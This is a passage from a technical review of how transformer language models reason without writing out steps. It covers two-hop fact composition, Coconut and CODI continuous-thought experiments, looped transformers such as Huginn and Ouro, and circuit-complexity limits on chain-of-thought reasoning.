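Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. Their explanation is that the model finds the first result too late to use it in the second lookup. This can happen because a transformer's feed-forward networks hold much of its factual knowledge, and different layers hold different parts of it. Suppose layers 8 to 12 can retrieve Yoko Ono from a vector that encodes John Lennon. If the model doesn't work out that the performer is Lennon until layer 15, the vector has already passed the layers that could retrieve Ono.

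Timing gives this some support. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it answered incorrectly. Four of the six models showed this delay. In the other two, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on questions the model got wrong.

The stronger test is back-patching, the method mentioned earlier of feeding a late vector back into an earlier layer. It repaired between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position. But a failure counted as repaired if any combination of source and destination layers led to the right answer, and a 32-layer model offers 496 such combinations. Without already knowing the answer, no one could tell which combination to use. Back-patching therefore shows that the model's lower layers were often able to complete the question, but it doesn't give a reliable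 estimate of how many failures are due to lateness.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) asks whether large models resolve multi-step questions one step, or hop, at a time, from earlier layers to later ones. It proposes that hop-by-hop circuits may not fully explain the models' behaviour.

### Facts a model can state but not combine

Lateness can't explain why some models that know two facts fail to combine them without writing out the intermediate step. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The facts were new, so no model could have memorised the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?". The training data included 450 worked examples of such combinations, and the test used 243 others. The models recalled the separate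 facts and usually combined them when they could write the intermediate name, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

If facts ended up in random layers, the marriage would be stored in a lower layer than the birthplace about half the time, so the wrong order alone should leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance.

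They suggested that models have trouble combining two facts because the name linking them may need different vectors as an output and as an input. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, but looking up where Hay was born requires "Hay" as an input. Writing the name down solves this, because "Hay" then becomes an input.

Results improved when the model already knew one of the facts. After training on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", Llama 3 8B could answer questions about who created Nadia's favorite language, or when it was released, about 20% of the time without writing out its reasoning. Because Nadia is fictional, shortcuts cannot explain this result. Balesni and colleagues found the improvement surprising and did not explain it.

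Two papers from 2026 help to explain this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts and some two-step combinations of them. It learned to answer new combinations if the fact needed for the second step had also appeared in combinations during training. When that fact had appeared only on its own, the model always failed, even though it could recall the fact by itself and had formed the bridge correctly by layer 5. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into output, so the upper layers never learn to look anything up from a hidden vector. Training them to do so helped, as did making the bottom four and top four layers share weights, so that a lookup learned in the lower half also worked in the upper half. This fits the results for Nadia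 and Scala if pretraining had already taught the model to use facts about Scala as a second step.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested whether models can reason with newly trained facts about real entities. Suppose someone trains a model to say that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The model can repeat this, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the leader of the old country or says "Japan". On 213 questions that chain facts this way, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% after ordinary training on the new facts, compared with 54% for the original model on the same chains with its original facts.

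Shi measured the vector where the prompt describes the person's country. At layer 24 of 28, it was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of the questions. Shi then replaced it with the vector that the original model produces for the word "Japan" and changed nothing else. In a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, this raised Qwen's accuracy to about 55%, up from 21–28% depending on the training method. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%.

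A new training method used the same idea. Alongside the usual objective, it penalises the distance

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

where h_t(d(s)) is the vector at layer t for a description such as "the country of citizenship of s", and e_t(o) is the original model's vector at that layer when it reads the new entity's name. A companion term holds other people's countries in place. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 71%, above the original model's score, without any two-step examples in the training data.

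Shi's replacement test comes close to the hidden-state comparison that Wang asks for. The prompt and the number of layers stay the same, the model writes no reasoning, and the control inserts an equally large vector for the wrong entity. The result therefore depends on the content of one hidden state, which is hard to reconcile with either H2 or H0 for this kind of question.

### The objection that these cases are shallow

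A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it involves little reasoning, since retrieving two facts or adding two small numbers is much simpler than proving a theorem. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large current models with written reasoning switched off combined two remembered facts only 37% to 64% of the time, and four or more facts at most 12% of the time. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess when a prompt contains irrelevant premises alongside the two they need.

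In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought partway through and asked the models to answer immediately. On school-level maths, the models often answered correctly before the text had stated the answer. This rarely happened on problems from AIME, a difficult competition.

Part of the reply is that some of the shallowness comes from training. Shi more than doubled a model's success rate without adding any layers or written words. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer that guessed among the irrelevant premises for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. But even simple cases may require a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about as simple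 as its authors could devise.

The more important reply is that the hidden trajectory can span several passes. A model can make several hops between written results, as in the transcript A, E, G, so even shallow hidden reasoning adds up over a long chain.

This reply, however, brings the view much closer to the working-memory view. If a long chain of reasoning passes through written results, both views have to predict that changing one of those results can change the answer. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the computation happens between the written results.

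## The view that vectors can replace written tokens

The first two views describe a standard transformer, which can return a result to its lower layers only by writing a token. Supporters of the third view want to change the design so that the model can return a vector to those layers instead.

One argument for replacing written tokens with vectors is that writing out reasoning wastes computation. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, point out that a model uses nearly the same computation on every token in a chain of thought, although most tokens only keep the text fluent and a few require difficult planning. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, add that some kinds of thinking, such as spatial reasoning, may be hard to put into words.

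### How much a vector can hold

The gap in capacity between a token and a vector grows with model size. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a token conveys at most 17.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, as many as about 3,700 tokens can convey. In the model built by Geiping and colleagues, one vector takes up as many bits as 5,280 tokens can convey.

The usable capacity is far lower, because a stored bit helps only if its two settings affect a later layer differently. Normalisation rescales the vector and discards its overall size. Rounding errors obscure the smallest differences between numbers. Layers read a vector by multiplying it by fixed matrices, so two vectors close together usually have nearly the same effect. Training must also produce some layers that write a distinction into the vector and others that read it.

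The figure of 17.6 bits per token is an upper limit too, since a predictable word conveys much less. A written chain can also run to thousands of tokens, all of which the model can consult later. By this arithmetic, a vector can carry more information per step than a token, but a trained model may not use the extra capacity.

### Feeding the last vector back in

Hao and colleagues call their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, in which it skips picking a token and uses its top vector directly as the next input:

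ordinary step: input(t+1) = e(x), where x is picked from softmax(W h_t)

continuous thought: input(t+1) = h_t

Here h_t is the top vector at position t, W is the final matrix, and e(x) is the vector the model looks up for token x. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to text, and the model writes the answer.

This supplies the arrow that a standard transformer lacks. In the pointer example, the four-layer model stopped at E. With this change, it could send the vector for E to the bottom of the next column and find F and G there. The lower layers would first have to learn to use a vector that the top layer produced. The same difficulty may have stopped models from combining the newly learned facts about Russ and Hay.

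Hao and colleagues taught GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to do this by gradually removing its written steps. They first trained it on complete written chains. At stage k, they replaced the first k steps with k × c continuous thoughts, using c = 2 for school maths and c = 1 for logic puzzles. They computed the training loss only on the remaining text, so a vector had to help the model predict what came next but didn't have to resemble the step it replaced. Training is slow because an example with n continuous thoughts needs n + 1 sequential passes.

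They tested the resulting model on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, ProntoQA and the harder ProsQA. In ProsQA, statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus" form a network with many dead ends, and the model has to find a path through it.

| GPT-2 trained with | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chains | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
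| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the gradual schedule | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| The schedule with no vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| The schedule with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Coconut beat written chains by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but nearly all of that improvement came from the training schedule. A model trained on the same schedule without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, and one with identical, meaningless pause tokens scored 96.6% (last two rows). People often cite the ProsQA result as evidence that vectors are better for planning, but these scores weaken that argument.

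The evidence for the vectors is stronger on GSM8K. A model using them scored ten points higher than one using pause tokens and twice as high as one that answered directly. It scored nine points lower than a model using written chains, but used about a third as many tokens.

Later versions of Coconut run on larger models. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes one called Switch, which is built on Qwen3-8B and scores 89.2% on GSM8K and 79.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It outscores every Coconut-style method tested at the same size. But Switch alternates between latent blocks and ordinary text, and reinforcement learning lowered its probability of choosing the latent mode from 0.85 to 0.48. Its scores therefore don't measure how well it would do with vectors alone.

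### Several paths in one vector

When several next steps are possible, a model reasoning in written tokens has to write down one of them. A vector could in principle represent several at once, which would let the model choose among them later.

Hao and colleagues looked for signs that a vector can hold several possible next steps by making Coconut return to words early. In one ProsQA puzzle, four categories were possible next steps. After one continuous thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. A model that had written "lempus" after the first step would have started down the wrong branch. Hao and colleagues compare Coconut's process to breadth-first search, in which a program explores every branch one level at a time. However, any uncertain language model spreads its probability over several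 next words, so the probabilities alone don't establish that Coconut used the vector to search several branches.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a vector can carry one. Their problem is graph reachability: given a list of one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two possible destinations, decide which destination can be reached. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. Their two-layer transformer gives each node its own direction in the vector, at right angles to all the others. The continuous thought after c steps is then

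t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is its size, and u_v is the vector for node v. In the example, the first thought is (A + B + C)/√3 and the second is (A + B + C + D + E)/√5.

The first layer copies each link's two ends into a single position, so that one vector holds "B leads to D". In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose starting node it contains, and attention adds the nodes at the other ends. A feed-forward network then removes weak, accidental entries and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. When the search ends, the model compares the two destinations with the vector and picks the one the vector contains.

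The number of steps this takes depends on the graph's diameter, D, which is the greatest distance between two connected nodes. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the best known method with written tokens takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes and is larger than D. Zhu and colleagues have not proved that a shorter written chain is impossible, and they list such a proof as future work.

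Their construction also uses only a small part of the vector's raw capacity. It gives every node a separate direction and sets aside two more areas of the same size for the ends of links, so a vector of 4,096 numbers could track at most about 1,360 nodes. Recording whether each node is reachable takes 1,360 bits, which is about 2% of the raw storage but as much as 77 tokens could convey. Directions that are only roughly at right angles would fit more nodes into the same space, at the risk of confusing them.

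To see whether training finds this solution, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions that needed three or four steps. The model was almost always right when it used continuous thoughts. With written chains, a two-layer model got about 75% right and a 12-layer model got 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The continuous thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones.

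However, the trained model didn't weight the branches equally. By the fourth step, its attention to links on the shortest path averaged 2.23, compared with 0.29 for reachable links overall, so the search had largely narrowed to the answer. Always using the shortest path as the training example might have caused this, but the model searched in much the same way when Zhu and colleagues used random nodes at the right distance instead. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) follows up by analyzing how training produces such vectors.

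Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same gradual schedule without vectors, a control that reproduced most of Coconut's success on the same puzzles. We can learn from the similarity between vectors what a continuous thought contains, but not whether the answer depends on it.

### Giving a model the wrong vectors

If a continuous thought carries an intermediate result, replacing it with a thought from another problem should usually make the answer wrong. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model on ProntoQA, with either written chains or five continuous thoughts, and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then randomly swapped the chains or thoughts between questions.

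The accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when it received the wrong written chain, but barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, when it received the wrong continuous thoughts. Across the four models, exchanging written chains changed between 53% and 75% of the answers, while exchanging continuous thoughts changed between 8% and 23%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the underlying model does the reasoning and the vectors act mostly as placeholders.

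A defender can object to the choice of test, because the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, while most MMLU questions mainly require knowledge. If the vectors contributed nothing to the answers on MMLU, swapping them would not hurt performance.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every step depends on the one before. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to compute

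s₁ = x₁, s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the list 6, 9, 4, the intermediate result s₂ is 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. They trained a three-layer transformer with CODI, a method in which one network learns to solve the problem both in writing and with six continuous thoughts. Training pulls the hidden state just before the latent answer towards the one that follows the written steps.

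On lists of three numbers, the vectors carried the intermediate result. Liang and Pan could decode s₂ from all six latent positions. They then changed x₂, which made the model's answer wrong, and restored one vector at a time from the original run. Restoring the vector at the marker that opens the latent mode corrected every answer. Restoring the first continuous thought corrected about 80% and the second about 70%, while restoring later ones corrected none. So the model used its latent positions, but it computed the intermediate result in the first few. It took x₃ directly from the prompt at the end.

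With lists of four numbers, both intermediate results were still present, but with five or more, Liang and Pan could reliably find only the last one or two. They also varied the number of continuous thoughts from one to twenty on lists of 32 numbers, and more thoughts did not reliably produce a longer chain of intermediate results. This is evidence against the explanation that the model had too few vectors.

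The model could still answer some long problems because arithmetic mod 50 often discards information about earlier steps. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so most of what came before no longer matters. If the inputs are random, about 59% of steps lose information. With a prime modulus such as 41, no step does, and the answer depends on the whole list.

| Accuracy by modulus | 41 (prime) | 48 | 50 |
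|---|---|---|---|
| Written chains | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CODI | 8.7% | 91.1% | 44.0% |
| Direct answers | 5.4% | 45.6% | 25.8% |

These scores cover lists of up to 32 numbers. CODI clearly beat direct answers only where the problem could be shortened. Written chains scored 28.7% with the prime 43, but still beat CODI by 20 points. Liang and Pan conclude that CODI compresses a calculation when it can, and fails when it has to keep each result exact.

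### A chess model and its silent thoughts

Kshirsagar tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B, before and after reinforcement learning. He first trained the model on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations in five sections, on topics such as king safety and possible captures. He then used a schedule like Coconut's to replace the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. Finally, 150 steps of reinforcement learning penalised illegal moves and rewarded legal ones according to their quality. The share of legal moves on 100 test positions rose from 48% to 61%. A version that reasoned entirely in words reached 52%.

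Kshirsagar then tampered with the four vectors in five ways. The table gives the percentage of legal moves.

| What fills the four positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
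| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The 58% in the second column comes from the same model as the 61%, and small numerical differences between runs explain the gap. Random vectors did no harm, but zeros did enormous harm. The result with zeros is weak evidence about the content of the thoughts, because the model had never received an all-zero input. In a repeat with 1,000 positions, on the model after reinforcement learning, removing the vectors caused a small but statistically reliable loss, and replacing them with the average or with noise still caused none.

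The continuous thoughts also held little content. The vectors for different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Kshirsagar tried to read them with a tool that, on written chess analysis, could identify the next piece the model would name 94% of the time. On the continuous thoughts, it returned mostly incoherent text. Kshirsagar concludes that the latent training improved the weights, and that the model doesn't use the continuous thoughts as a scratchpad when it plays.

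Defenders reply that the model still wrote the other three sections of its analysis after the silent ones, so it could work out whatever it needed there. They add that it was barely reasoning about chess in any format, since it found the best move on 9% or 10% of positions at every stage, about as often as choosing a legal move at random would. When the schedule replaced a third section with vectors, legal moves fell to 19% and Kshirsagar stopped the schedule. All of these results come from single training runs.

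Reinforcement learning also could not directly improve the vectors, because it adjusted only the probabilities of written tokens. Kshirsagar tried a version that could send a training signal to the vectors, but only 50% of its moves were legal. That signal was approximate and had a known bias, which might explain the failure.

The best counterexample is Switch. On problems that it had solved using its latent mode, replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size lowered accuracy from 100% to 90.5%, and skipping the latent steps lowered it to 81%. The Switch paper takes this as evidence that the latent steps contribute to the model's answers. Part of the drop might be an artefact of testing only problems the model had already solved, since any disturbance could then only lower the score. Even if the whole drop is real, the model still solved nine in ten of these problems with random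 vectors. The vectors seem to matter somewhat in Switch and hardly at all in the chess model, and Kshirsagar leaves open whether the subject, the base model or the choice of problems explains the difference.

### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers take a different route. Instead of sending the top vector to the next column, they run it through the same layers again before the model produces a token. Geiping and colleagues trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors e. A block R of four layers then updates a hidden state s, which starts as random numbers:

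s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r

Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. The block receives e again on every loop, which keeps the calculation tied to the input. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. The number of loops varied at random during training, so users can choose it when they run the model. All columns loop together, so training can process the whole text in parallel, unlike in Coconut.

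The loops clearly improve this model's performance. On GSM8K it scored 0% with one loop and 42% with 32. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin model on the same data, but with only one pass through the block. Early in training, the twin scored 2% and the looped model 10%.

But in these tests the model was writing out its steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suppressed the writing and found that Huginn did far worse on GSM8K, no matter how many loops it ran. The study also searched the loops for intermediate results in arithmetic problems and found little sign of them, though its methods could have missed some. So in Huginn, loops improved written reasoning but could not replace it.

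The largest openly documented test is Ouro, which a team led by ByteDance trained in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, a small gate gives the probability of stopping there, and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the first three loops, the accumulated probability is 0.1, then 0.37, then 0.685, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model stops after the third loop.

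The smaller Ouro model scored 78.9% on GSM8K and 82.4% on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B, which has almost three times as many parameters, scored 72.9% and 59.6%. However, the models had different training data, and Ouro's included many worked solutions. The Ouro versions trained for long reasoning also write chains of thought. Using them, the larger version scored 64.7% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 73.0% for Qwen3-8B, though it scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on a set of olympiad problems.

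More loops helped only up to about the number used in training. The larger reasoning model got 3% on AIME with one loop, 70% with three and 39% with eight. Reinforcement learning did not significantly improve the results. Ouro's developers suggest that the small models may have had little left to gain. The developers also had trouble with standard software, which requires every token to pass through the same number of layers.

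A small controlled experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence that loops can replace written steps. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model got 11% right. Running the same three layers four times raised this to 92%, while an ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, got 35%. Looping helped models combine what they had already learned, but did not let them memorise more facts.

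Loops also take time and memory. Every loop adds a pass through the block and, in a standard implementation, another set of keys and values for every token (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Ouro avoids most of the extra memory use by keeping only the last loop's keys and values while it writes, which left its GSM8K score almost unchanged. Keeping only the first loop's cut the score to 18.7%, so later tokens depend on results that the model doesn't have until it has looped. Whether the leading commercial models loop is not publicly known. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops as a rumour.

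### What should happen if vectors are enough

If vectors can replace written tokens, a model with enough of them should solve problems that are too deep to answer directly, and deeper problems should need more vectors or more loops. The nested arithmetic results fit this prediction, but CODI's results on long lists don't, because extra vectors did not produce extra steps.

The content of the vectors should also matter. When experimenters changed a carry in written multiplication, the model usually produced the result that the altered carry implied. Replacing one problem's continuous thought with another's should likewise move the answer towards what the new vector implies, and random vectors should hurt performance much more than they did in the chess model. This prediction applies only to models that have no other way to get the result, because a model that can recompute it from the prompt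 or write it out later could pass or fail the test for reasons unrelated to the vectors.

If the superposition argument is right, vectors should help most on problems with many branches and little on a single chain of pointers, where there is only one path to hold. A fair test would need the control that Hao and colleagues included, which keeps the same training schedule but replaces the vectors with pause tokens. It would also need harder puzzles than theirs, because the schedule alone solves 95% of those.

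## What each can compute in principle

The necessity argument compares a model's number of layers with the depth of a task, but for most tasks nobody knows the depth. Complexity theorists instead study how the number of sequential steps must grow as the input gets longer, which is more tractable. Their results describe limits on what a model can compute when it answers immediately, writes out reasoning steps, or loops, regardless of the weights training produces.

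### Five cups and 1,024 shuffles

Suppose five cups stand in a row, each hiding a different object, and someone shuffles them 1,024 times. A model reads the list of shuffles and has to report the final order. Researchers call this kind of task state tracking.

The order is easy to store. Five objects can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so storing one takes log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits, well under the 17 bits that one token can carry. Updating it is harder. The obvious method applies the shuffles one at a time, which takes 1,024 sequential steps. A model that writes out its steps can do this by writing one token for the order after each shuffle.

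A quicker method merges the shuffles before applying them. Suppose one shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, and the next swaps places 2 and 3. The cup that starts in place 1 goes to 2 and then to 3, the cup in place 2 goes to 1 and stays there, and the cup in place 3 goes to 2. The two shuffles therefore combine into one, which you can work out without knowing what is under any cup. So you can merge all the neighbouring pairs at the same time, which turns 1,024 shuffles into 512. Another round leaves 256, and after ten rounds there is one.

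This takes 1,023 merges, so the amount of work has hardly changed, but the longest chain of dependent steps has fallen from 1,024 to 10. The method suits a transformer well because its columns all work at once. However, each doubling of the list adds another round, so a model with a fixed number of layers will succeed only up to some length. It could handle lists of any length only if there were a method whose number of rounds didn't grow with the list.

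### Circuits and their depth

Theorists study that possibility with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that read bits and output a bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If all the gates at one level work at the same time, depth measures time and size measures total work. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a method needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.

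| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Polynomial-size circuits whose depth stays fixed as n grows | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n | Tracking five cups |
| P | Ordinary programs that run in polynomial time | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Gates in a TC0 circuit can read any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count in very few levels. TC0 lies inside NC1, and NC1 lies inside P.

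Tracking the five cups is in NC1, because merging in pairs takes log₂ n rounds and each merge needs only a small circuit. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the task is also as hard as anything in NC1. If fixed-depth circuits could solve it for every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same, which most theorists doubt.

The method a circuit can use depends on the number of cups. With two cups, it only has to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd. With three or four, it can still break the task into a fixed number of rounds of counting. With five, the shuffles form a non-solvable group, so the task can't be broken down this way.

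### Models that answer at once

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier result that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0. The result assumes that the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, and that each number inside the model has on the order of log n bits for an input of length n, enough to record a position in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a review, reports that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them in TC0.

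The rough reason is that each layer can be translated into a circuit with a fixed number of levels. The feed-forward network turns one vector into another. If the input vector holds c × log₂ n bits in total, a lookup table for the network has n^c rows, which is polynomial in n. Attention adds at most n numbers, and majority gates can do that in a fixed number of levels. A fixed stack of layers therefore also becomes a circuit with a fixed number of levels.

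Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups correctly on every list of every length. This doesn't rule out a model that is right 99% of the time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by defining a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on random inputs. The paper uses the 60 "even" shuffles of five cups, those made from an even number of swaps. On long enough lists of even shuffles, the ceiling is 1 in 60 plus a negligible amount, so a model that answers at once can do only negligibly better than guessing. This result also assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the task.

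He and colleagues then trained small transformers on even shuffles without a chain of thought. They gave the models the correct running result at every position, so a lack of feedback can't explain the failures. Models with two layers tracked about the first 8 shuffles correctly, models with four layers about 30, and models with eight layers about 110. These limits stayed roughly the same however long the list of shuffles was.

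Past that point, the models used a shortcut. On lists of 128 shuffles from several groups, their accuracy matched that of working out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the shuffles and guessing the rest. With all 120 shuffles of five cups, that part is only whether the overall shuffle is even or odd, so a model using the shortcut guesses among 60 arrangements instead of 120 and does better than chance without tracking the cups.

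### Why dots don't help

Dots printed before the answer add columns but no layers, as the pointer example showed. A TC0 circuit can already have any polynomial number of gates, so adding a polynomial number of columns still leaves a TC0 circuit.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if it receives n³ padding tokens or the width of its vectors grows as fast as n³. To get past TC0 by width alone, the width would have to grow faster than every power of n.

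Unlike a dot, a written order of the cups depends on what the top layer computed. The dots are all fixed before the model starts, so they could have been in the prompt. *Ceiling of a Task* extends the argument to models that do write. If a model's finished chain of thought is replaced with dots, random tokens or a repetition of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, no matter how it was trained.

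Padding can still help with problems inside TC0, where a wide, shallow circuit is enough. A later section describes filler-token experiments designed to find such cases.

### What written steps add

In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal measure the power of a chain of thought by its length. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps, where t may grow with n. Then

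TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors

TIME(t) contains the problems a simple computer can solve in about t steps, SPACE(t) contains those it can solve with about t cells of memory, and ⊆ means "is part of". So a model that writes t steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computation can solve in t steps, but none that needs more than about t² + n² steps.

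| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | Still at most TC0 |
| About n | Any task with a fixed number of states, including the five cups |
| About n² | Also whether one node of a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The lower bound comes from constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and moves one cell at a time. Each written token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The next step depends on the symbol in the current cell. To retrieve that symbol, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, then finds the last time the machine was there and copies the symbol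 it wrote.

Attention computes averages instead of sums, which complicates the lookup. If the machine is at cell 3, a column that averages over 10 positions gets 3/10, while one that averages over 50 gets 3/50, and the model must treat these as the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a "layer-norm hash". The model also computes 1/10 or 1/50 and rescales the vector (x, y, −x, −y) to length one, where x is the average and y is this second value. Both columns then get (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, and two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 only if the cells match.

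However, cells 3 and 4 have an inner product of about 0.997, and for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. Ordinary attention would blend neighbouring cells, so the proof uses an idealised attention that puts all its weight on the highest score. It also adjusts how the transformer normalises its vectors. The upper bounds hold with or without these changes.

The tokens in this design are the kind of record that Levy and colleagues describe, and nobody would recognise them as an explanation.

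The chains in the second row of the table are short enough that a circuit of fixed depth can check every possible chain at once. This is surprising, because ten written orders seem like they should help with a ten-round problem. Suppose the vocabulary has just two symbols and the model writes ten of them. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains. For each one, the circuit checks whether every symbol is what the model would have written after the symbols before it. It then outputs the answer that follows the one chain that passes. In general, a vocabulary of V symbols allows n^(c × log₂ V) chains of length c × log₂ n, which is polynomial in n. Once the chain has n symbols, there are at least 2ⁿ possibilities, too many for a circuit of polynomial size to check this way.

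A transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any circuit with T gates, up to a constant factor, according to a theorem by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) that Xu and Sato (2026) restate in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. The model writes the output of one gate per token. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network applies the gate. The theorem allows a different model for each input length n, and the model's vectors have about log n entries.

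The amount a model has to write in these designs therefore depends on the size of the circuit, not its depth. Merging shuffles in pairs doesn't help a model that writes one gate at a time, because it still has to write out about as many results.

### What a few more layers add

A growing number of layers can exploit the ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

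can carry out any task of length n that has a fixed number of states. For the five cups and 1,024 shuffles, that comes to 45 layers. Each doubling of the list costs four more. A 32-layer model could handle 64 shuffles and an 80-layer model could handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which is what you get if you leave out the rounding.)

Merrill and Sabharwal's method works like merging in pairs. It builds on a construction in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* by Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2022), which named these parallel methods "shortcuts". The earlier construction needed different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a version with a single set of weights, in which the model repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times and then runs nine more layers. On 1,024 shuffles, this looped model runs 89 layers but stores weights for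 only 17.

A model can also split the computation between its layers and its written tokens. A 32-layer model that combined about 60 shuffles before writing each new order would need fewer than 20 tokens for the whole list.

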